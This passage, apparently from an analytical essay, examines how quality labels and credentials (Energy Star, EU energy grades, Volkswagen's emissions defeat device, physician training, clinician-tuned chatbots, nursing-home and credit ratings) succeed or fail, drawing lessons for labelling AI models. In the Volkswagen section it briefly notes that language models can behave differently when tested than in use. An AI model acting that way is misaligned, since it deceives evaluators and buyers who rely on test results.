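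These checks need a budget and staff, and the program has recently had trouble keeping both. In 2025, the Trump administration planned to eliminate Energy Star, according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades*. It later chose to move the program to the Department of Energy instead. EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) dates the agreement to March 3, 2026, and the transition plan to August 28. The agencies expect to complete the transfer by July 2027. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reports that Congress secured $33 million for the program, but that staff cuts had slowed the certification of new products. Sellers of efficient products have good reason to want a label that buyers believe, and some have defended the program. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path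 from EPA to DOE* (2026) describes how the group, a trade association for plumbing and heating suppliers, lobbied to protect the funding.

### What buyers and manufacturers do with a threshold

American refrigerators must carry a label estimating their yearly energy cost, and efficient models may also carry the Energy Star. In *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, Houde (2014) used sales data and a demand model to estimate which of the two influenced buyers. Some buyers would pay far more for the star than the electricity savings were worth. Others considered electricity costs but not the star, and a third group appeared to ignore both. Houde concluded that the star acts as a substitute for information that is more accurate but harder to use. He estimated that imperfect information cost buyers $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold, a small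 amount relative to the appliance's price.

Accurate testing cannot prevent buyers from overpaying for certified refrigerators. Every refrigerator with the Energy Star label meets the standard, but the label doesn't show how much each one saves, so buyers have to guess. Manufacturers take advantage of this. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) found that the price premium on certified refrigerators exactly matched the average amount buyers were willing to pay for certification, so most of the benefit buyers might have had from the label went to the sellers. A price premium for a labelled AI model would likewise be poor evidence that the label helped buyers much.

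Houde also found that manufacturers design refrigerators to sit right at the certification requirement, a pattern economists call bunching. If the threshold were 400 kilowatt-hours a year, for example, a manufacturer would gain a lot by cutting a design's use from 410 to 399, but would get no further credit from the label for reaching 350. The threshold improves products that would have fallen just short, but gives manufacturers little reason to improve the rest. Buyers should therefore expect a labelled product to be only slightly better than the threshold.

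### Irish homes just inside the better grade

Bunching is harder to interpret when the person awarding the grade has some discretion. Irish homes get one of 15 energy grades, from A1 to G, based on estimated energy use per square meter. An assessor records more than 130 characteristics of the home, such as its insulation and heating system, and software estimates energy use from these rather than from meter readings. The software shows the grade while the assessor is still entering data, so the assessor can see when a home is just short of the next grade up.

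Collins and Curtis (2018), in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, studied homes whose owners had received grants for energy improvements. Each home had a rating for its condition after the work and an estimated rating for its condition before. Collins and Curtis fitted a smooth curve to the ratings on either side of each threshold and compared it with the actual number of homes there. In the post-work ratings, more homes than expected fell just inside the better grade and fewer just outside it, at every threshold from B3/C1 down to F/G. The excess was about 4.5% of assessments, or 5,106 homes. It was generally largest where the letter changed, as from D1 to C3, and smaller between grades with the same letter. The estimated pre-work ratings had no such excess.

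Owners have a reason to want a higher grade, since each step up the scale is associated with a price about 1% higher. But the bunching at the grade thresholds could have come either from owners who fitted a few more efficient bulbs to reach the next grade or from assessors who recorded bulbs that were not there. Collins and Curtis looked for signs of cheating by assessors and found no conclusive evidence of it. Among assessors with at least 300 assessments, none was especially likely to award ratings close to a threshold, and stronger competition between assessors in a county was not consistently associated with more bunching. The only characteristic that jumped noticeably at the thresholds was the share of low-energy lighting, which is cheap to install. They judged that real improvements were the simplest explanation.

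Hyland, Alberini and Lyons, in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, interpreted bunching in Irish ratings as a sign that assessors are lenient near the thresholds. Even Collins and Curtis, in the conference slides *Distortions in the distribution of BERs*, had described the lighting entries as "manipulated" and difficult to audit. The ratings from before the work are smooth, but that doesn't show whether the later bunching reflects real improvements, because nobody had much reason to push the earlier ratings over a threshold, honestly or otherwise. The lighting entries don't show it either, since it is as easy to record bulbs that don't exist as to install real ones. To find out, someone would have to revisit a random sample of homes just inside a threshold and count the bulbs. Collins and Curtis recommended on-site checks of this kind.

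### When every refrigerator got an A

European energy grades lost much of their meaning even though they were accurate. When the label appeared in the 1990s, an A marked an unusually efficient refrigerator. As manufacturers improved their products, A became common, so the EU added A+ and A++ for refrigerators, and later A+++. According to the European Commission, about two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 had an A, and by 2017 more than 90% had an A+ or better. By then, EU rules had banned most new refrigerators below A+, so a shopper who took A+ for a high grade could end up with one of the least efficient models legally on sale.

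The extra grades also seem to have weakened the label's influence. In a 2012 study by Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen, German consumers choosing between televisions gave less weight to efficiency and more to price when the scale ran up to A+++ than when it ended at A.

In March 2021, the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and lamps followed in September. It set the new thresholds so that hardly any existing product would earn an A, which left room for improvement. A refrigerator could drop from A+++ to C without using any more electricity. The law requires the Commission to review a scale once 30% of the products sold reach A, or 50% reach A or B.

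Grades can rise because products improve or because graders become more lenient. Refrigerators' measured electricity use fell as their grades rose, so the improvement was real and the EU only had to move the thresholds. If manufacturers had been inventing their measurements, moving the thresholds would not have helped, because the new grades would still have been based on false numbers. A regulator can tell whether products have really improved only if it keeps the measurements behind the grades and has someone repeat them. This is a reason to publish an AI model's test score and the version of the test along with any grade.

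### The car that recognized its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests, but the results misled people who relied on them. During an American emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software detected tests by monitoring steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

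Researchers at West Virginia University came across the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the legal emissions limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed every time. GAO noted in 2010 that appliance manufacturers might use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Language models can also behave differently in a test than in use.

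A record of how Volkswagen made the cars could in principle have exposed the software. But American rules already required manufacturers to describe any device that changed how the emissions controls worked, and Volkswagen didn't disclose the software. Neither the disclosure rule nor the official emissions test caught it, and it was discovered only through a different test.

### When measurement beats a record of origin

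A measurement is more useful to a buyer than a record of origin when people agree on what to measure. Everyone who pays for electricity wants a refrigerator that uses less of it, and a buyer who knows how much it uses has little need to know where the compressor came from. Reliability in an AI model means different things to different buyers. A law office may care most about invented citations, and a hospital about missed diagnoses. A reliability grade is more realistic for a narrow job, such as transcribing dictation, where buyers can agree on what counts as an error.

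The test also has to stay stable, so that scores from different years can be compared. This is harder for AI models than for refrigerators because developers can train a model on the test questions. To prevent this, testers can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but then they have to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

Someone has to keep checking what customers receive. Energy Star's certifiers test products already on sale. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to send questions through an ordinary customer account without revealing that they are a test. The test has to be repeated because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

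A record of origin is more useful where measurement is too slow or too expensive. Checking that a bulb lasts its rated 15,000 hours means running it continuously for more than 20 months, and the shop may have stopped selling it by then. Rare mistakes by AI models are also hard to measure. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million answers, a tester would have to check about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

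## Doctors' training, and models tuned by doctors

Medicine is a good place to test whether knowing how someone was trained can substitute for measuring their performance. Deaths and serious complications are too rare for a patient to compare two doctors by their results, but she can usually look up where they trained. Researchers with millions of hospital records can check whether that information would have helped her. Their findings are relevant to AI because some developers of health chatbots now advertise that doctors helped train the model.

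### Where a doctor trained

After medical school, American doctors spend several years in a residency, treating patients under supervision in one specialty. The best evidence that the place of training matters comes from obstetrics. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a study of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, attended by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programs. Asch and his coauthors sorted the programs into fifths by how often their graduates' patients had major complications, such as hemorrhage, infection or severe tearing, after adjusting for differences between the patients. The rate was 10.3% for the best fifth and 13.6% for the worst, a difference of about one birth in 30.

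If a program's graduates had few complications of one kind, they usually had few of the others, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap. But the researchers ranked the programs by their results, which guarantees some gap between best and worst. They did not test whether a woman could have identified the better programs by reputation. A program's name helps her only after someone has followed its graduates' patients and published the ranking, and such research is scarce. Of the 97 studies in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, this study was the only one that linked where doctors had trained to how their patients later fared.

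The better programs may have attracted better students. To test this, Asch and his coauthors adjusted for scores on the national licensing exams, which they had for 74% of the doctors, and the programs' ranking barely changed. Either the residencies taught skills that mattered, or the exams didn't measure the talent that did. Asch argues that a patient has little reason to care which explanation is right, since she gets a good obstetrician either way.

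The prestige of a doctor's medical school predicts much less. *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking* (Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) examined 996,212 emergency admissions of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. It compared general internists (doctors who treat adults without surgery) within the same hospital. Patients of doctors from higher-ranked schools were no less likely to die within 30 days. On the magazine's primary care ranking, 15.7% of patients treated by graduates of the top ten schools returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.1% for schools ranked 50th or lower. There was no such difference on its research ranking.

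The residency study sorted doctors by their colleagues' results, and the medical school study sorted them by a magazine's ranking, so the two don't establish that only residency matters. If someone ranked medical schools by how many of their graduates' patients died, a gap would probably appear there too.

*Quality of care delivered by general internists in US hospitals* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2017) found no reason to count a foreign medical degree against a doctor, as some patients and employers do. It covered 1.2 million Medicare admissions and 44,227 internists, 44% of whom had trained abroad. Within 30 days, 11.2% of the foreign graduates' patients had died, compared with 11.6% of the American graduates' patients, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The gap was slightly larger among hospitalists, who treat only hospital patients. They usually work in shifts, so chance largely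 decides which patients they get. The result may not hold everywhere, since earlier studies of surgeons in two US states and of patients in Ontario found no difference.

Selection is a more likely explanation than better schools abroad. Only about half of the foreign graduates who apply for an American residency get a place, compared with 94% of American graduates, and many of those who succeed have already completed one residency at home. A patient can learn from the degree where the doctor started, but not about the selection that came afterwards. A company that tests twenty base models and picks a foreign one has made a similar selection, but customers couldn't learn that from a label giving only the country of origin.

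### Exams and certificates

Doctors who finish a residency can seek board certification, a credential beyond the license to practice. In internal medicine, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) grants it to those who pass an exam. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists through 455,120 hospital stays. Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8% lower among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam than among those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency predicted neither deaths nor readmissions.

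ABIM (2025) reported a similar result for a newer test, which certified doctors take in quarterly installments. Doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days. The study used patients the doctors had treated in the two years before starting the test, so studying for it cannot have produced the difference, and the score signaled only skill the doctors already had.

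ABIM depends on doctors valuing its exams, and Bradley Gray, who led the 2024 study, works there. Similarly, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the organization that helps run the national licensing exams, studied those exams in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* Among 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania, they found that a doctor's score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds of the patient dying in the hospital. These affiliations don't justify dismissing the findings, since deaths are hard to misreport and the samples are large. But they make it worth noting that the link in the 2024 study was weaker at 30 days, when doctors with top scores had only 3.5% fewer deaths.

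All of this evidence concerns scores, but patients normally see only whether a doctor has the certificate. Abulela and colleagues found no significant link between certification and deaths after accounting for licensing scores and other characteristics. In *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013) reviewed the older literature and found no strong support for the assumption that certified internists' patients do better. Like the Energy Star label, a certificate doesn't show the differences among those who qualify for it.

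Renewing the certificate has also made little measurable difference. ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990 and began to require renewal every ten years. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. Hospitalizations that good outpatient care might have prevented rose at almost exactly the same rate in both groups. Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year in the group that had to renew. In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared doctors holding the two kinds of certificate at four veterans' medical centers and found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. The study included only 105 doctors,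 so it could have missed a modest effect.

These results are compatible with the findings on exam scores, because an exam can distinguish better doctors from worse ones without improving them, and nearly all the doctors in the renewal studies had already passed one.

### Why some credentials predict more than others

Credentials seem to predict performance best when they concern work close to what the doctor will do. Obstetric residents, for example, train by delivering babies, which they continue to do in practice. In Japan, surgeons can earn a certificate specifically for operations on the esophagus. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* cites a study in which 1.7% of certified surgeons' patients died of causes related to the operation, compared with 2.2% of other surgeons' patients. Supervisors' ratings also predict outcomes better when the outcomes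 match what was rated. According to *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, ratings of trainees' professionalism and communication were associated with how patients rated the same doctors about a year later.

How closely a measure matches the care being judged doesn't fully explain how well it predicts results. Licensing exams test general medical knowledge, yet they predicted deaths in Pennsylvania. They didn't explain the ranking of obstetric programs, perhaps because knowledge matters more for recognizing a stroke than for repairing a tear from childbirth.

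Doctors also keep learning after their training ends. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, tracked 1,864 new obstetricians through two million deliveries. On average, their complication rates fell by 0.18 percentage points a year, and the improvement continued for about a decade. Nearly all of them improved with experience, but those in the best quarter in their first year were still ahead of those in the worst quarter 15 years later. This lasting gap helps explain how a residency program could predict complications years afterwards. An AI model's weights do not improve with practice unless the developer trains it again, so a training record might in principle stay accurate for longer for a model than for a doctor, but developers replace their models every few months.

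A credential without a date can also mislead, because standards rise for everyone. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* tracked difficult liver and pancreas operations in Japan from 2014 to 2020. In 2014, the adjusted odds of a patient dying were 0.82 times as high with certified surgeons as with uncertified ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By 2020, compared with the same 2014 baseline, the odds were 0.52 times as high with certified surgeons and 0.67 times as high with uncertified ones. An uncertified surgeon in 2020 was therefore probably no worse a choice than a certified one in 2014. A year makes much more difference with AI models, so an old model tuned by physicians could easily be worse than a new one tuned without them.

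### Accredited hospitals

Accreditation applies the same idea to a whole institution. An American hospital that wants Medicare payments must either pay a private organization to accredit it or accept inspection by its state. About three quarters choose accreditation, and The Joint Commission controls more than 80% of that market. Its inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and look more at staff, equipment and procedures than at how patients fare.

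*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used 4.2 million Medicare admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
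| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of the hospital, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals higher. Hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

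Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong as a guide for patients. The difference in deaths among medical patients, 0.4 percentage points, is as large as the one between foreign and American graduates. It missed the significance threshold because the researchers had sensibly set a stricter one to allow for making four comparisons. The study also compared accredited hospitals with hospitals inspected by the state, not with hospitals that had no oversight. It shows that paying for a private inspection instead of a public one benefits patients little, if at all.

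Pellegrini (2019) responded that 135 of 170 published analyses favored accreditation or certification, and that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. His second point is fair, since a check on how a hospital stores its drugs shouldn't be expected to affect every cause of death. But it also makes the favorable count less impressive, because a hospital preparing for an inspection will improve on whatever the inspectors check. According to Lam and colleagues, much of the earlier research measured equipment and procedures, many of which The Joint Commission itself emphasizes.

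### What doctors do for an AI model

A banner on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine advertises the site's search tool as "Physician-trained medical AI". It appears above an article by Hoffman and Ramjaun (2018), in *Quick Take*, on the study that found almost no link between a doctor's medical school and her patients' outcomes. The phrase doesn't specify what the physicians did. They might have written answers for the model to imitate, compared pairs of answers, drawn up grading criteria or given general advice. Written answers and comparisons can change a model's weights directly, while general advice may have no effect on the model.

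OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is one of the fuller accounts. It describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The experts helped define how the model should respond, wrote ideal answers and rated different models' answers. OpenAI reported that, after it updated the model, 65 to 80% fewer responses fell short of the behavior it wanted.

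OpenAI also ran tests on deliberately difficult conversations. An automated grader checked whether answers followed its guidelines, and clinicians separately compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and the older GPT-4o.

| Subject of conversation | Compliant answers, previous GPT-5 | Compliant answers, updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
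| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated tests showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' reviews. On psychosis, the share of responses the automated grader marked noncompliant fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians found a 39% reduction. The two tests used different comparison models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous, and both results still point to real improvement. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that such conversations involve an estimated 0.07 to 0.15% of weekly users, which is hundreds of thousands of people a week because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

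Clinicians who judged the same answer agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on what share of the answers were desirable. If half were, and each clinician approved half of the answers at random, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time. If 80% were, and each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

OpenAI also mentioned its experts in a statement about lawsuits over its chatbot, where it had other reasons to seem careful. It asked readers to reserve judgment and said it was working closely with mental health clinicians. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone judge how the chatbot behaved in the cases before the court.

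Doctors can also help test models. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 health conversations. A language model uses the criteria to score the answers. One criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance. Because the conversations and criteria are public, other people can run the test on any model they can access. Buyers can then rely on a performance label based on the doctors' expertise, without having to trust a description of the training.

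HealthBench also complicates claims about expert tuning. Doctors who tried to improve answers from OpenAI's models raised the scores of answers from the September 2024 models, but not of those from the April 2025 models. Doctors may still catch mistakes that the scoring criteria miss, but a few more ideal answers from them might add little to a model that already writes at that level.

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can use people's medical records. The announcement credited more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on the company's models over 600,000 times. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York then tested the product on written cases. They reported in *Nature Medicine* that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. It recognized textbook emergencies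 such as strokes but did worse on less obvious ones. Written cases leave out the follow-up questions a worried user might ask, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher. Still, a buyer would not have expected this result from the number of physicians or the amount of feedback.

### Whether the raters' identity changes the model

Experts' examples can change a model considerably. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google used a few dozen examples from clinicians to tune a general model that did well on medical exams but answered patients' questions poorly. A panel of clinicians found that the share of answers in line with scientific consensus rose from 62% to 93%, about the same as for clinicians' own answers. Potentially harmful answers fell from 30% to 6%.

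This is the best case for taking "tuned by clinicians" seriously, because the same model went from bad to good after clinicians contributed. But the researchers did not tune another copy on examples from, say, medical journalists with good reference books, so the result doesn't show that the contributors had to be clinicians. Some of the improvement may have come from showing the model what a careful, complete answer looks like, which a capable layperson could also do.

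Other research has varied the raters. Dalia Ali and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate models' answers for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers tuned models on the ratings of different social groups, the models behaved differently. So who rates the answers can affect how the finished model behaves, at least on matters of taste and values. Medical facts leave less room for such differences, though clinicians' judgments about how firmly to urge a distressed person to seek help may be closer to values than to facts.

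Ali and colleagues also found strong effects from choices that are not listed on any label. Keeping the raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing them with the majority's rating. Two developers could hire the same physicians, ask them the same questions and still end up with noticeably different models because they combined the answers differently.

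### From "doctors took part" to "the advice is good"

The inference works only if doctors can recognize good advice when they read it. They usually can, and do so better than most laypeople, who can't spot a plausible but wrong dose. Their disagreements do little to undermine this where medicine has a settled answer. In mental health, where they disagreed on about a quarter of answers, the choice of clinicians matters more. A developer that gets only one rating per answer will train the model partly on the personal views of whichever clinician gave it.

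For the disclosure to signal quality, the doctors' judgments must also have influenced the model. OpenAI's figures make that plausible for the 2025 update, but merely stating that experts took part does not. Even large numbers are hard to interpret, since 600,000 pieces of feedback could be careful assessments or clicks on a thumbs-up button.

Treating tuning by doctors as a quality signal also assumes that the model will do as well in conversations unlike those the doctors saw. Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that this should not be taken for granted in medicine.

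Advice that doctors approve may not make people better, just as good procedures at an accredited hospital need not lead to fewer deaths. OpenAI measured whether answers matched the behavior its experts had helped to define. That was reasonable, because nobody could ethically wait to see which users came to harm, but it doesn't show whether a person in crisis who reads the approved answer goes on to call someone. Studies of doctors could count deaths because hospitals record them, while a chatbot's developer rarely finds out what happened to a user after the conversation.

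Even if all of this holds, developers of poor health chatbots can hire doctors too, so the label helps a buyer only if they do so less often than developers of good ones. A careless developer would find it harder to match a detailed account of what the doctors did than a count of how many were hired, provided that someone checks the account.

Asch argues that a woman who uses the program rankings is more likely to find a good obstetrician than one who ignores them, even though the rankings are not the strongest signal and nobody fully understands why they work. The label could help buyers in a similar way. Developers that pay for clinicians may tend to be careful in other respects, and a buyer would benefit from that care whether or not the clinicians themselves improved the model. But Asch could say this because he and his coauthors had followed the patients of more than 4,000 doctors. Only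 a handful of companies make the leading models, too few to separate the effect of hiring doctors from other differences between the companies.

Medical researchers can't put the same student through two residencies to compare the results, but a developer can tune two copies of one base model, with physicians rating the answers for one copy and well-instructed laypeople rating them for the other. A separate panel of doctors could then grade both copies without knowing which was which. If the copies did equally well, buyers could ignore the disclosure that physicians rated the answers. If the physicians' copy did clearly better, the developer could publish that result, which would be more persuasive than the number of physicians it hired.

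## How certifiers inflate grades: nursing homes, bonds and pollution audits

A developer that published such a comparison would be grading its own work, and if it hired the panel of doctors, it would be paying its judges. Many established grades have the same weakness, which can lead to grade inflation, a rise in grades without a matching rise in quality. Grade inflation has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

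### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

At a 2007 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked why Americans found it easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. The next year, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees both insurance programs, began rating nursing homes from one to five stars.

A home's overall rating started with the number of stars it received from an inspection. The home then reported its own staffing and quality measures, and CMS turned each report into a separate star rating. Five stars on either report added a star to the overall rating, and one star on either took a star away. A home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore reach five through the figures it reported itself.

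Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 Californian nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. They found that 125 homes rose from three stars to five in this way, while only four fell from five to three. Homes with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for homes with three. Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars overall grew from 35% to 55%, while the distribution of inspection stars stayed the same.

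That contrast proves little, because inspection stars are relative. Only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*, so the distribution would have stayed the same even if every home in California had improved.

Complaints to the state health department are better evidence. Among homes with five stars overall, those with only three from inspectors averaged about 4.1 complaints, while those with five from inspectors averaged 2.4. Homes with three inspection stars that stayed at three overall averaged 4.6, close to the 4.1 for those that rose to five, so the self-reported stars apparently added almost no information. Homes with four inspection stars were an exception. Those that gained a fifth star overall had significantly fewer complaints than those that did not, so some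 of their reported improvements may have been real.

Han and colleagues also estimated how common inflation was. They selected presumably honest homes, which had gained no stars from their own reports and had few complaints, and modeled how those homes' ratings depended on traits such as size and ownership. They then flagged any other home whose rating was higher than the model could explain. Depending on how strict they were, they flagged between 6% and 12.5% of the suspect records. The range in the published version, *Winning at All Costs* (2018), was 6% to 8.5%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. Neither range is very reliable, because the method would also flag unusually good homes that had earned their extra stars and would miss homes that exaggerated only a little.

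Comparing homes' reports with records that someone else kept gives a more direct answer. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Nursing home data blemishes the ratings*, a condensed version of a 2021 New York Times investigation, describes several such comparisons. University of Chicago researchers found that homes had failed to report about 40% of the residents who went to the hospital after serious falls between 2011 and 2015. In 2018, CMS began collecting daily payroll records instead of asking homes for their average staffing. The average staffing figures fell sharply, which suggests that many homes had been exaggerating.

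Payroll records are harder to falsify, but a home can still choose whom to put on the payroll. At one home in North Dakota with five stars for staffing, administrators accounted for half of the nursing hours in 2019. The home said it had ample staff and followed the rules.

The inspections had problems too. At more than 800 homes, the inspection fell on the best-staffed day of the year. If inspectors came on random days, that would happen at about 40 of the country's 15,000 homes, or somewhat more if they came only on weekdays. The Times concluded that many homes knew when to expect the inspectors, although managers could also have called in extra staff after the inspectors arrived.

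Inspectors could also be lenient about what they found. They concluded that an employee at a five-star home in San Diego had raped a resident, but classified the violation as causing only potential harm, which helped the home keep its five stars. A second Times investigation, from December 2021, found at least 2,700 similarly dangerous incidents that the ratings had left out, according to a summary by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. The Times also found that Oklahoma's inspection agency had called nursing homes its "clients". The word suggests capture, though it isn't proof. Capture means that a certifier has come to serve those it certifies instead of those who rely on its certificates.

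The Times also found that residents of five-star homes were about as likely to die of Covid-19 as residents of one-star homes. This is weaker evidence of inflation than it sounds, because outbreaks depended heavily on how many people in the surrounding area were infected, and even an uninflated rating from 2019 might not have predicted them.

### Bonds: paying for a grade and shopping for one

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the market. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. The change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings with people who hadn't paid for them. Regulations often require insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated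 bonds, so some investors need bonds with high ratings even if they doubt the ratings are accurate.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model a market in which issuers pay for their own ratings. An agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer decides whether to buy that rating and have it published, and the agency earns nothing if the issuer declines. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take the published rating at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers and it loses future business.

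An agency with a bad signal therefore weighs a fee now against a possible loss later. Suppose the fee is $1 million and a default would cost the agency $20 million in lost business. Inflating the grade pays if the chance of default is below 5%. In a recession, a bad investment might default 15% of the time, so the agency would do better to be honest. In a boom, the chance might drop to 2%, and it would gain by inflating the grade. Booms also bring in more trusting investors, which makes a high grade worth more to the issuer. The model thus predicts the most grade inflation just before a crash. Bolton and colleagues cite research showing that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

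Grade shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose half of all bonds are good, and each agency gives a top grade to 90% of good bonds and, by mistake, to 10% of bad ones. The agencies' mistakes are independent, and the issuer publishes a top grade if it can get one from any agency.

| Agencies the issuer can try | Good bonds with a top grade | Bad bonds with a top grade | Chance that a bond with a top grade is good |
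|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 79% |

An investor who saw both agencies' grades would be better off than with one agency, because a bond with two top grades would have a 99% chance of being good. In the model, two agencies can be worse than one mainly because the issuer can hide the worse grade and trusting investors won't suspect it. Investors who know that the issuer could have tried two agencies will be suspicious of a single rating, much as in the unravelling argument.

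Bolton and colleagues considered a reform that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had negotiated with the three agencies. It requires issuers to pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's motive to inflate ratings. But the issuer can still hide a bad rating, so the reform also needs a rule that every rating be published. An agency paid regardless of the rating also has less reason to work carefully, so someone may have to supervise its methods.

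### Did a third agency make ratings worse?

Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch to test whether competition helps. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed differently where Fitch had gained more.

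Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies rated speculative ("junk") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high.

Shopping probably doesn't explain this. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all American corporate bonds, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can add a Fitch rating but cannot drop the other two. (Issuers of structured products, which are bundles of mortgages or other loans, can avoid a rating by withholding the data behind them.) Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and a good reputation is worth less if a competitor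 will take some of those profits anyway.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default as well in those industries as elsewhere. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, accounted for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. That casts doubt on the claim that competition raised grades, though it doesn't by itself explain why the grades predicted defaults less well.

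Competition also seems to have different effects in different markets. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which insurers' ratings became more informative after a second agency entered the market, and another in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay stock analysts, if indirectly, and find out within months whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years. The evidence here doesn't show that competition among certifiers always lowers standards, but it gives little reason to expect that competition reliably raises them.

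### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

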